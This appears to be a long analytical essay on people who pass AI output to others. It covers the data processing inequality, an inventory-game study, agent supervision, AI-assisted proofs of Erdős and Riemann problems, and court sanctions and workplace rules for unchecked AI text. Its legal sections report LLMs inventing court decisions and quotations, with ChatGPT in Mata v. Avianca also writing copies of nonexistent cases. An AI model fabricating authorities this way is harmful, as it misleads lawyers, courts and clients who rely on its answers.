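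The cardiologist Eric Topol writes that two more randomised trials of breast screening are using the AI from MASAI, one with 140,000 women in Norway and one with 400,000 in the United States. Trials of that size take years. MASAI's final results came out almost five years after the first participants enrolled. LLMs change much faster, so a company that uses them would need a quicker trial it can repeat with each new model. A company whose agents produce 1,000 answers a day could collect the 5,000 for its trial within a week.

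## Does the person in between add information or lose it?

Tests of how well people check AI output begin after the model has written its answer. By then, the person in between may already have made the answer better or worse by choosing what to ask and what to tell the model. Gruhn assumes that recipients would do at least as well by asking the model themselves, partly because they would control the context, but that control helps only if they know which facts matter.

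Suppose a man's leg swells up a week after a long flight, and he has his son ask a chatbot about it. The son types "swollen leg, what should I do?" He leaves out the flight and the fact that only one leg is swollen, both of which make a blood clot more likely. The chatbot lists several causes and advises seeing a doctor the same day if the swelling is on one side. The son also loses information when he passes on the answer, because he tells his father only that it's probably nothing, but to see a doctor if it gets worse.

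Suppose the father mentions the flight half the time, whoever he is talking to. If he asks the chatbot himself, he tells it about the flight in 50% of cases. If the son asks for him, forgets a fifth of what he hears and garbles one answer in ten, the father gets sound advice that takes account of the flight in only 36% of cases. A nurse in the son's place would have asked about travel. If she always asks and garbles one answer in twenty, the figure rises to 95%. A good chatbot might ask about travel too, which would remove most of the nurse's advantage.

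A theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality, describes the son's position exactly. Let T be the true cause of the swelling, M the model's answer and R the reply that the father receives. The quantity I(T; M) measures how much the model's answer reduces uncertainty about the cause. If the son's reply depends on the cause only through the model's answer, then

I(T; R) ≤ I(T; M)

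If the son pastes the whole answer, the two sides are equal, and a summary can at best keep them equal. He can do better than the model only by using information about the cause that isn't in its answer, such as what he sees when he looks at the leg. The same limit applies before the model writes, because its only information about the father comes from the son's question. Poorly chosen questions may also partly explain why the doctors in Goh and colleagues' study scored lower with GPT-4 than GPT-4 did alone.

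However, the inequality doesn't account for the effort a reader needs to extract what is useful from a text. A sender who cuts six hundred words to the two sentences that matter adds no information in the formal sense, but may save the reader ten minutes.

### People in an inventory game

In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) added a person to the end of a chain containing a traditional algorithm and an LLM. Participants played a game in which they managed a shop's stock of one product, deciding how many units to order each period. Unsold units cost money to hold, and the shop lost the sale when a customer found the shelf empty.

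The algorithm estimates demand from past sales and orders enough to reach a target level of stock. It assumes that demand is steady and that every order arrives on time. The LLM received the algorithm's recommendation, the date and a description of the product, and it could depart from the recommendation.

The 69 participants played up to three games each, with a different product and division of labour in every game. The researchers assigned these combinations at random and collected 187 results. A score of 1 would mean meeting all demand without ever holding leftover stock, which no real player could expect.

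| Who decides how much to order | Average score |
|---|---|
| The algorithm alone | 0.376 |
| A person who sees the algorithm's recommendation | 0.466 |
| The LLM, which sees the algorithm's recommendation | 0.482 |
| A person who sees both recommendations and the LLM's reasons | 0.534 |
| The LLM, with written guidance from a person every four periods | 0.464 |

Putting a person at the final step raised the algorithm's score by 24% and the LLM's by 11%. Chance differences between players are unlikely to explain either gain (p = 0.0098 and p = 0.000009).

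When people could only send the LLM written guidance, the score was slightly lower than when the LLM worked alone, and clearly lower than when a person made the final decision. Guidance affects an order only through how the LLM interprets it, so a player who has spotted a problem can still fail to get it across. Baek and colleagues think stronger models or more frequent guidance could narrow the gap.

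People improved on the LLM mostly by understanding the situation better. They tended to depart from its advice just after a jump in demand. They ordered fewer blazers than it recommended in summer and more as autumn approached. In one game some orders never arrived, but the algorithm kept counting them as stock in transit and so ordered too little. The LLM sometimes accounted for this and sometimes followed the algorithm, and players corrected its recommendations by ordering more.

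The players needed no private knowledge to make these corrections, because they saw much the same sales history and product description as the LLM. The gain came from their judgement, so their role was more like that of a checker than an informed sender. A real shop manager might also know that a competitor is about to close, but the experiment does not estimate the value of such knowledge.

The result is better than Vaccaro and colleagues' average, probably in part because players learned after every order what customers had bought. Most of the earlier studies in that average lacked such feedback.

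The main limitation is that there were only three products. For each one, the researchers compared players who had the LLM's advice with a player alone or the LLM alone, whichever did better. The average differences were 0.048, −0.012 and 0.022, and only the first is clearly different from zero. The LLM was already doing well alone on the product with the negative difference. A company that sells 10,000 products can't tell from these results which of them need a person.

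The researchers also asked whether individual players gained, or whether weak players had just copied the LLM while strong ones ignored it. Nobody played the same game both with and without the LLM, so they compared the distributions of scores. For example, if 70% of the better-of-two scores are at or below 0.5, but only 10% of players with the LLM's advice score that low, then at least 60% of players must have gained. By this method, at least 60% gained on one product, 36% on a second and 30% on a third. But with only about 20 players in each group, chance alone will usually produce some gap between the two distributions, so the lower figures are weak evidence.

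### Facts that are not in the code

The inventory players could see nearly everything that mattered, but engineers often can't. That is why Luke Burton says, in the comment Luu prints, that the agents on his team's months-long Bazel conversion needed constant supervision.

A program might wait two seconds before it sends a file, and an agent can read every line of the code without finding the reason. If a customer's old system loses files that arrive too quickly, removing the delay will break something. If that customer left years ago, keeping the delay wastes time. The engineer may not know which is true either, but an engineer who realises that the answer is missing can ask the person who deals with the customer. Burton adds that when a team learns that nobody uses a feature it has preserved, it also has to ask which other decisions rested on keeping that feature.

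Burton describes his role as a mixture of tester, engineering manager and architect. He worries that a badly specified prompt could lead to a design that his team would later have to undo. He leaves an agent alone only when the task has little value and failure is acceptable. He thinks that asking an agent to "convert this to Bazel" and walking away won't work for many months at least, and may never work.

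Luu adds that someone has to notice when a task is unlike most of what the model learned from. He found that agents were much worse at obscure programming languages than at popular ones, even though their training had included both. A recipient who doesn't know this could ask the same model the same question and trust the answer too much.

This is one engineer's account of one project, with no comparison to a team that let its agents run unsupervised. Some of the missing facts may have been in old emails or support tickets that an agent with access could have searched. An agent could also write to the customer's account manager itself, although Brockman's colleagues at OpenAI resented requests like that. If agents learn to find such facts, Luu's dilemma will apply to the engineer who now supplies them.

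### An amateur and an Erdős problem

Most of these complications don't arise in mathematics. The statement of a famous open problem is public and complete, so there is no customer to ask about it, and anyone with a subscription can give it to the same model. Gruhn's premise should therefore hold better here than almost anywhere else.

In April 2026 Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, gave GPT-5.4 Pro one of the many problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. It concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. The set {4, 6, 9} is primitive, but {2, 3, 4} isn't, because 2 divides 4. Each set A of numbers above 1 has a score:

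f(A) = the sum of 1/(a log a) over every number a in A

Erdős and two colleagues conjectured in 1966 that if every number in a primitive set is very large, the score can't be much more than 1. The best proven limit was about 1.399, from Jared Duker Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford.

The method derived from GPT-5.4 Pro's answer starts with a number and repeatedly divides it by randomly chosen factors. Every number in the chain divides the ones before it, so a primitive set can contain at most one of them. With a suitable starting number and probabilities, the chain has a chance of about 1/(a log a) of including each large number a. Over a primitive set, those chances add up to at most 1, which gives the conjectured limit, apart from an error that shrinks as the numbers grow. The formula for the probabilities was well known in related areas, but Scientific American's *An amateur just solved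 a 60-year-old math problem* reports that nobody had thought to apply it to this kind of question. The mathematician Terence Tao told the magazine that the people who had tried before had all taken "a slight wrong turn at move one".

Price contributed very little mathematics. In pr337h4m's Hacker News thread, *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*, a reader posted a copy of the prompt. It contains the problem, an instruction not to search the internet, and a note that a proof may need creative and novel elements. The model then worked for 80 minutes. Lichtman, who had tried to prove the conjecture and got stuck, could have written the same prompt.

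Price told Scientific American that he didn't know what the problem was, and that the AI's answer "looked like a right solution". He sent it to Kevin Barreto, a second-year mathematics student at Cambridge, who saw that it was important and alerted experts. Lichtman called the raw output "quite poor" and said it took an expert to understand it. He and Tao then shortened the proof. Everything in the shorter proof might already follow from the longer one, in which case they added no information by the data processing inequality, but other mathematicians could now follow the idea and use it.

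Alexeev, Barreto and six colleagues, including Price, Lichtman and Tao, soon applied the method to several other problems. Their paper, *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (2026), also discloses who did what. GPT-5.4 Pro found the first proofs of two conjectures in autonomous runs. For a third result, people supplied the main construction and suggested two of the steps. The human authors wrote and reviewed the final proofs, sometimes starting from the model's versions.

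Price's success is weak evidence of how often this works, because people rarely announce the problems a model failed to solve. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tried to measure the rate in *FrontierMath Erdős*. They chose 68 problems for their interest and difficulty, all still open in August 2026, and gave each of five AI systems $300 per problem and no human guidance. In the first results, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3%) and the other systems solved none.

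At a success rate of 3%, someone who tries 20 problems still has a 46% chance of solving at least one. Price regularly gave Erdős problems to the model, so part of his contribution was repeated attempts. His problem may also have been easier than those 68. Tao thought it had turned out easier than people expected.

Models do far better on problems that are known to have short solutions. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, used ten problems with known solutions of at most 12 pages. With 24 hours and no human input, GPT-6 Astra solved seven in October, and ProofCouncil, a system built on it, solved nine. A person who could tell which open problems have short solutions would therefore add a great deal. Price doesn't seem to have known that about his. Reviewers judged that only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions cited earlier work adequately, so a person could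 still improve the citations afterwards.

### Encouraging Claude and steering it

Jarred Sumner, who works at Anthropic and isn't a mathematician, contributed persistence. He asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. According to Anthropic's August 2026 report, Claude tried 650 ideas, all of which failed. Sumner told it to try again, and over the next day and a half it coordinated about 60 copies of itself while he mostly sent messages such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself".

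Claude didn't prove the hypothesis that time, but it showed that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line, up from 41.6%. Two of the company's mathematicians then studied the result and wrote a shorter account for experts. *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* (Howlett, 2026) describes a similar case from July, in which OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol proved a conjecture after someone told it not to give up.

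Anthropic thinks the encouragement helped Claude overcome its initial scepticism. That is plausible, but the company didn't describe a run without it, and more computing time might have had the same effect. A short program that sends "keep going" every hour could easily replace a person who offers only encouragement.

Levent Alpöge, one of the two mathematicians who checked Sumner's result, released a full proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026 that he had found with Claude. Alpöge writes that he had planned since his student days to work on the problem and had tried to learn every tool he might need. He saw how two quite different ideas might combine in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. From then on Claude "far outpaced" him. For a sum over the numbers up to X, for example, it suggested repeating one construction √X times,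 which he expects to astonish other mathematicians.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a timeline from 6 October to 16 November, which begins with a result from OpenAI. Alpöge recognised in that result a weaker form of an argument he knew from a related problem. Someone without his training could have read the same result and given it to Claude, but would have been much less likely to see why it mattered.

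Expertise may not explain why Sumner got a partial result and Alpöge a full one, because Alpöge worked later and could draw on results that didn't exist in August, and perhaps on a better model. Nobody has reported giving the same version of Claude the same starting material and only encouragement. Alpöge may also have made the proof worse, since he warns that he may have built "strange suboptimal choices" into it. The original has about 17 million lines, far more than it needed, since a version of about 76,000 lines followed five days later. But the extra length doesn't show whether Alpöge or Claude was responsible for it.

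Alpöge says he doesn't yet understand everything he published. He has little mastery of one of the main areas the proof uses, and says that parts of his timeline paraphrase an AI summary that "might make zero sense". In those parts he comes close to merely relaying AI output. But he disclosed this, and he chose carefully what to pass on. He withheld more than 250,000 pages of ordinary mathematical text that Claude had also produced, calling it "slop", and released only the version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

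Readers could therefore rely on the proof without relying on him. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers checked it within a day. Dozens of people ran the code, and several independent programs confirmed that each step was valid. But a program can't establish that a formal statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis. For that, the communities relied on a statement that experts had already vetted, and used two tools to confirm that Alpöge's library proved exactly that statement.

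Understanding the proof is taking longer than checking it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files passed his own checks by 21 November. The next day he posted a 265-page draft guide, written with the help of three AI systems and meant to explain the proof in the style of ordinary mathematics. The draft still reduces the central inequality to 13 hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright. Someone who closes those gaps won't make the result more certain, but may enable other people to use the ideas.

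### Giving both people the same model

A company could test Gruhn's premise with questions that its staff once asked colleagues and whose answers it now knows, such as what caused last year's crashes. Everyone would use the same model. Some recipients would ask it without help from the sender, and others would ask it with a few lines of the sender's notes. A third group would receive the model's answer to the sender, pasted unread. The rest would get a reply that the sender wrote after reading and checking the model's answer. Graders would mark each recipient's conclusion without knowing which help the recipient had, and the company would record how long the sender and recipient each spent.

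Suppose recipients who ask the model themselves find the right cause in 60 cases out of 100, and those who receive a pasted answer find it in 55. Gruhn would then be right that passing on the answer makes things worse. If the sender's notes raise the figure to 75, the sender has useful information that fits in three lines. If the sender's own reply raises it only to 77, reading and rewriting the model's answer added little beyond the notes and may not have been worth the time.

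The company would need roughly 360 questions for each arrangement to reliably tell a 60% success rate from a 70% one, or somewhat fewer if every arrangement got the same questions. Some should be questions that people asked a particular colleague because of what that colleague knew, and others should be general, such as what an error message means. The notes ought to help much more with the first kind.

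The company could then repeat the test with an agent that can search its logs, support tickets and messages. If the sender's notes no longer helped, their advantage would have been mostly access to records. Any remaining advantage would probably come from things nobody had written down, such as the large customer's request for the export to run twice.

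## Do penalties and written rules make people check?

An engineer who knows enough to correct a chatbot's diagnosis may still send it to a manager without reading it. Courts, employers and online communities try to prevent this by holding the sender responsible for the text. If that works, people should catch more wrong outputs before passing them on. Courts have the longest record of doing this, because lawyers have to sign what they file and judges publicly explain their penalties.

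### How an invented case reaches a judge

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions. An LLM asked for such decisions may invent them, with plausible parties, a real court and a quotation that no judge wrote. People call these inventions hallucinations. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about them, *AI Hallucination Cases*.

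One of its earliest entries is Mata v. Avianca, a passenger's injury claim against an airline. The passenger's lawyers said their research subscription gave them little access to federal cases, so they used ChatGPT. Their filing cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the decisions, the passenger's lawyers handed in copies, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, largely because they had stood by the cases after the challenge.

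A search in a legal database would have exposed any of the six within minutes. Software made for lawyers lowers the risk but doesn't remove it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study in which research tools that look up real documents before answering still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time.

Involving more people doesn't guarantee a check either. EDRM's *Reasonable or Overreach?* (2025) discusses Johnson v. Dunn, in which three experienced litigators at a large American firm submitted two motions with five citations that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had added the citations to a colleague's draft, and nobody looked them up before filing.

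The errors have also become harder to spot. Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, cites a federal appeals court that observed that the errors are now often false quotations or false statements of law. If the cited case is real, searching for its name won't reveal the error, so someone has to read the decision.

### From fines to suspensions

After Mata, Willison (2025) expected the publicity to "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake, but he later called this naive. Judges have since imposed harsher penalties than fines. In Johnson v. Dunn, Judge Anna Manasco publicly reprimanded the three lawyers and removed them from the case. She reasoned that if fines and embarrassment deterred lawyers, there wouldn't be so many earlier cases for her to cite.

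In June 2026 the federal appeals court for the western United States fined two immigration lawyers $2,500 each in Lnu v. Blanche and suspended them from practising before it for six months. Five days later, a judge in Mississippi ruled on a fee dispute, Withers v. City of Aberdeen, in which both sides had used fabricated citations. According to the law firm Steptoe, she removed all four lawyers and barred two of them from her district for two years. A suspicious opponent is usually a safeguard against false citations, but it can't have helped much in that case.

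Some of these penalties are for what lawyers do after someone finds the error. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, points out that the court in Lnu v. Blanche might have been more lenient if the lawyers had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they corrected their filing. This usefully encourages lawyers to own up, but it gives them less reason to check beforehand.

Oregon's Court of Appeals fines lawyers $500 for a false citation and $1,000 for a false quotation. ComplexDiscovery describes a lawyer who filed at least 15 false citations and nine false quotations, which added up to $16,500 in fines. The court reduced the total to $10,000 because he had adopted new ways of checking.

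We can use the price list to estimate whether a fine alone would persuade a lawyer who cares only about money to check citations. Suppose a brief has 20 citations, each takes five minutes to look up, and the lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour. Checking them all costs $500. If each citation has a 2% chance of being invented and the court notices half of the inventions, the expected fine, at $500 per invention noticed, is 20 × 0.02 × 0.5 × $500 = $100, so this lawyer would skip the check. But the lawyer has about an 18% chance of getting caught at least once. If one in ten of those caught loses $50,000 of income to a suspension, the expected cost of not checking rises by about $900, and checking becomes worthwhile.

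Catching more invented citations would have the same result, and research on crime generally finds that the likelihood of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes free tools that compare citations with court records. A court that ran every filing through such a tool could send back a brief with an invented case on the day it arrived. At present, the opposing side often finds the invented cases and may have trouble recovering the cost. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge had to order a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his use of AI, after he gave them the "runaround".

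### What the number of cases can show

*AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Ochsner) reports that Charlotin's database listed 712 cases in December 2025, when he was finding five or six new ones a day. By 23 November 2026 it listed 2,334. But *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the number of new cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth.

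The fourth-quarter figure is probably too low, because decisions take time to reach the database. If the quarterly figures go by the date of the decision, courts had issued about 1,630 of the decisions now in the database by 17 May 2026. The database listed only 1,455 on that day, so it was about five weeks behind. A similar delay in November would explain the whole fourth-quarter drop. The 19% fall between the first and third quarters is more reliable.

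Rodriguez (2026), in *Harboring No Hallucinations*, argues from the earlier rise that sanctions under the federal rule on court filings have failed to deter lawyers. He notes that individual fines have ranged from $250 to $7,500. Judge Manasco's reasoning was similar. But the number of cases depends on four things:

cases = N · p · (1 − d) · r

N is the number of filings that people prepare with AI, and p is the chance that the AI's draft contains an invention. As before, d is the share of these inventions that someone catches before filing. Of the rest, r is the share that a court notices and writes about. Penalties are meant to raise d, but N, p and r can change at the same time, as in this hypothetical example.

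| Year | N | p | d | r | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10,000 | 10% | 80% | 30% | 60 |
| Second | 20,000 | 10% | 85% | 60% | 180 |
| Third | 20,000 | 2% | 70% | 60% | 72 |

In the second year, lawyers check better than before, but the number of cases still triples. In the third year, they check worse, but the number falls by 60% because the AI makes fewer mistakes.

N has almost certainly risen. Hicks cites surveys in which 96% of summer associates at American law firms said in 2026 that they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Judges and opponents now know what to look for, which raises r, although false quotations from real cases may lower it again. Robert reports that Charlotin mostly credits the recent fall to better AI models and tools, which means a lower p. If Charlotin is right, neither the earlier rise nor the recent fall shows whether sanctions work.

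The total also mixes lawyers with people who represent themselves and have no licence to lose. In October 2026, Vaquill counted 885 American entries for self-represented people and 587 involving lawyers. Entries involving lawyers had risen from 207 in 2025 to 361 in a little over nine months of 2026, so the threat of suspension had not stopped their growth. Only 116 of the 587 recorded a professional sanction, and where there was a sum of money, the median was $3,000.

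Nobody knows how many inventions go unnoticed. UNC Law Library calls it "somewhat chilling" that we see only the people who got caught.

A penalty might still change how the person who pays it behaves. The legal writer Bryan Garner thinks a lawyer who has paid a personal fine is unlikely to skip the check again. But in April 2026 the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who, according to Scientific American, had promised not to cite invented cases again and then did so in the next sentence. NYSBA's *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era* describes a New York case in which more than half of the invented cases came after the other side had pointed out the problem. These examples concern warnings more than fines, and they are weak evidence of how often warnings fail, because a lawyer who starts checking after a warning doesn't appear in the news again.

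### Deloitte's refund

Consultants can lose money over unchecked output too. In 2025 Deloitte's Australian firm delivered a report on the system the government uses to enforce welfare recipients' obligations. The report cited academic papers that don't exist and quoted words that a federal court never wrote (Paoli, 2025, Fortune). Deloitte refunded a little over A$97,000, about 22% of a contract originally worth A$440,000, according to CFO Dive.

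In its apology to the government, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The firm therefore had a process for checking, which the client had paid for, and it had a client and a reputation to lose, but the errors still got through. A welfare academic who read the report noticed them and told a journalist, whose enquiry appears in correspondence that the department, DEWR, published.

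Eight months after this publicity, which should have warned other consultants, Hale (2026) described in *A major KPMG report on AI* another report full of hallucinations, from one of Deloitte's main competitors. One more bad report doesn't show that the refund had no effect, since firms that began to check more carefully would not have made the news. But one embarrassing case was not enough to make every firm check carefully.

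### What different rules ask for

Outside courts, some organisations' written rules require people who pass on AI output to check it. Others require disclosure, ban AI text or remove the reward for sending it.

| Organisation | What it did | Who does the work of enforcement | Before-and-after data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLVM, a project that makes tools for building software | Requires contributors to read and understand AI-assisted work before they request a review | Reviewers, many of them volunteers | None known |
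| curl, a program for transferring data | Stopped paying for reports of security flaws | The security team, which still has to read the reports | Some, but models improved at the same time |
| Hacker News | Bans generated and AI-edited comments | Readers who flag comments, and moderators | None known |
| Polarsteps, a travel app company | Requires staff to disclose AI use and to make sure the text reflects their own reasoning | Colleagues and managers | None known |
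| Leapsome, a maker of personnel software | Requires staff to stand behind every word | Colleagues who ask what a sentence means | None known |

LLVM's rule comes closest to requiring senders to check the output themselves. Contributors must also be able to answer questions about their work, so reviewers can test them with follow-up questions. A contributor could paste the question into a chatbot, though, so the test works best in a live conversation. Asking questions also takes up the reviewer's time, which the rule is meant to protect, unless most contributors comply without being asked.

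The curl project removed one reason to send unchecked reports when it stopped paying for reports of security flaws at the end of January 2026. It also warned that it would ban and ridicule people who wasted its time. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, had found that the share of reports describing a real flaw had fallen from more than 15% to less than 5% in 2025. Within a few months of the change, he was describing far fewer worthless reports and many good ones, often about flaws found with AI. This is the closest thing to before-and-after evidence on the list, but AI had also become much better at finding security flaws by then, so ending the payments may explain only part of the improvement.

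Rules can require people to disclose whether they used AI and checked its output, but their answers are hard to verify. In February 2026, members of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, debated two tick-boxes for people submitting drafts, one asking whether they had used AI and the other whether they had personally verified its output. In an email in *AI disclosure*, Carpenter (2026) defends the idea and quotes two objections. John Levine expected the people with the worst drafts to lie. Christian Hopps doubted that someone who posts a document unread would admit it, especially once people knew that others were using the answer to filter out submissions.

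Hopps described a different approach at FRR, a project that makes software for directing internet traffic. FRR reviews all code before accepting it and doesn't ask whether AI wrote it. That removes the incentive to lie, but a person who sends 50 unread changes still takes up as much of the reviewers' time as before. Carpenter agreed that this approach makes sense for code, but he thought standards documents were different because people may later dispute who owns an idea or who is to blame for it.

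To enforce a ban like the one on Hacker News, moderators have to recognise AI text, which gets harder as models improve, and they may mistakenly remove a person's own stiff prose. Such a ban does suit a discussion site, where the point is to hear from other people, and it doesn't require moderators to work out whether a generated comment is correct.

Business Insider reported the rules at Polarsteps and Leapsome, and Mats (2026) summarises the report in Swedish in *Är du en ”meat proxy”?*. Leapsome also wants each document to state why it exists and what the reader should do, and, like Clay, it doesn't accept "AI wrote it" as an answer. Part of the rule is easy to enforce, because a reader can see at a glance whether a document states its purpose. But someone has to ask to find out whether the sender can defend every word, and a junior employee may not want to ask a director.

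People can also follow the visible part of a rule and ignore its purpose. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who led the AI subcommittee at a firm that had its own AI policy and had trained over 200 staff. When he learned that quotations in his filing weren't real, he only deleted the quotation marks, so the filing still misdescribed the cases. The court fined him $2,500 and did not penalize the firm.

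### Experiments on accountability

Researchers can't use court records and company policies to separate the effect of a penalty from everything else that changes, but psychologists have done so in the laboratory. In 2000 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task with an automated aid that sometimes failed to report a problem or gave wrong advice. They told some students they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. These students missed fewer problems and followed less of the wrong advice than students who didn't have to account for anything. Students who had to account for something else, such as their speed, didn't improve in the same way.

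This suggests that it matters what people are held accountable for. If Cigna's doctors responded as the students did, the company's monthly scorecard of cases handled would have made them faster without making them more careful.

However, in an experiment that Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues reported in 1998, telling airline pilots they would have to justify their performance made no clear difference. Pilots who already felt responsible for how they used the automation did check it more and make fewer errors, but the experimenters hadn't caused that feeling, and careful pilots may just be more likely to report it. Only 25 pilots took part, too few to rule out a moderate effect. Professionals who already expect inspections may also have less room to improve than students.

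Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed research on accountability in 1999 and concluded that being accountable makes people think harder only under certain conditions. People need to know before they decide that they will have to explain their decision, and they shouldn't know which answer their audience wants. The audience should also be well informed and care about how the decision was made. People who know which answer the audience wants tend to give that answer. An employee whose manager is enthusiastic about AI may therefore find it safer to approve the AI's answer, even if a rule makes the employee responsible for errors.

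Rules that demand more effort can make people check less. In 2025 Jacob Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people review AI suggestions in a data-labelling task. Some only had to flag wrong suggestions, while others also had to correct them. Those who had to make corrections engaged less with the task and accepted more wrong suggestions. A company that tells its staff to fix every error they report could get the same result.

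None of these experiments tested whether someone who uses an LLM every day still checks its output six months after a rule is introduced, which is what a law firm or a software company most wants to know. The students' task took a single session, and a long run of correct answers may weaken people's sense of responsibility as it weakens their attention.

### When there is no time to read

A penalty can change only what people are able to do differently. A clerk who must decide 600 cases in an eight-hour day has time to give 96 of them (16%) a proper five-minute review, and has to click through the rest. If a proper review catches 60% of the AI's errors, the clerk will catch about 10% of them, however large the fine for missing one. A larger fine might make the clerk resign, but a replacement would have the same 600 cases.

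The objection is weaker for invented cases than for false accounts of real ones. A lawyer can look up 20 citations in well under two hours, and often much faster with a free tool, so lack of time is rarely a good excuse for citing an invented case. Checking an account of a real case means reading the decision. If each takes half an hour, the same brief needs ten hours, and threatening lawyers will not produce a proper check if their firm allows three hours for the whole job. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 American cases involving lawyers and found that most of the lawyers worked alone or in small firms, where nobody else may be available to share the reading.

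Penalties can still help if they fall on whoever sets the workload. Castel made the firm in Mata jointly responsible for the fine, which gives a firm a reason to allow time for checking. Written rules often put the risk on the people doing the work instead. Illingworth (2026), in *How to Write an AI Policy Worth Having*, observes that it is easier to draft a document that transfers risk than one that helps someone with a deadline. He read 19 British university policies closely and found that 12 seemed to be about learning but were actually about detection and discipline. If an employer makes staff responsible for every word without lowering their targets, the rule mostly determines who is blamed for errors, because staff have no more time to check than before.

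### Introducing a rule in stages

Courts could test a rule by introducing it at different times in different places. Suppose 20 courts agree to require lawyers to confirm that they have opened every decision they cite. Four courts, chosen at random, start in January, four more in April, and so on. Each quarter, researchers take a random sample of filings from all 20 courts and look up every citation, whether or not anyone has complained.

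Researchers have already measured this in science. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, with a conservative estimate of 146,932 invented citations in 2025. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports that nearly 300 papers from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025 had at least one invented reference, and that half of these papers came from the most recent conference. A conference that introduces a rule could therefore compare its rate of invented references before and after, and with the rates of conferences that didn't introduce one.

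Suppose the share of filings with an invented citation falls from 4% to 1.5% in courts with the rule, and from 4% to 3% in courts that don't have it yet. Better models and wider publicity affect both groups, so they account for about one percentage point of the fall, and the rule accounts for the other 1.5. Looking only at the courts with the rule, before and after, would attribute all 2.5 points to it. Researchers would need about 2,300 filings in each group to reliably tell a 2% rate from a 1% rate, and somewhat more because filings in the same court tend to be similar. They would also need to read a smaller sample in full to check for false quotations, which could remain as common as before even if a rule reduced invented cases.

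Florida's Supreme Court amended its rules in May 2026 to require filers to verify that the legal authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately, according to UNC Law Library. Researchers could compare Florida's filings from before and after the change with those of neighbouring states, although one state would provide much weaker evidence than 20 courts adopting such a rule in random order.

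An employer could run the same kind of trial team by team. Some teams would get a rule to check what they send, others would get the rule and lower output targets, and the rest would carry on as before until their turn came. If only the teams with lower targets sent fewer errors, the employer would know that the rule alone had not helped and that staff had needed more time.
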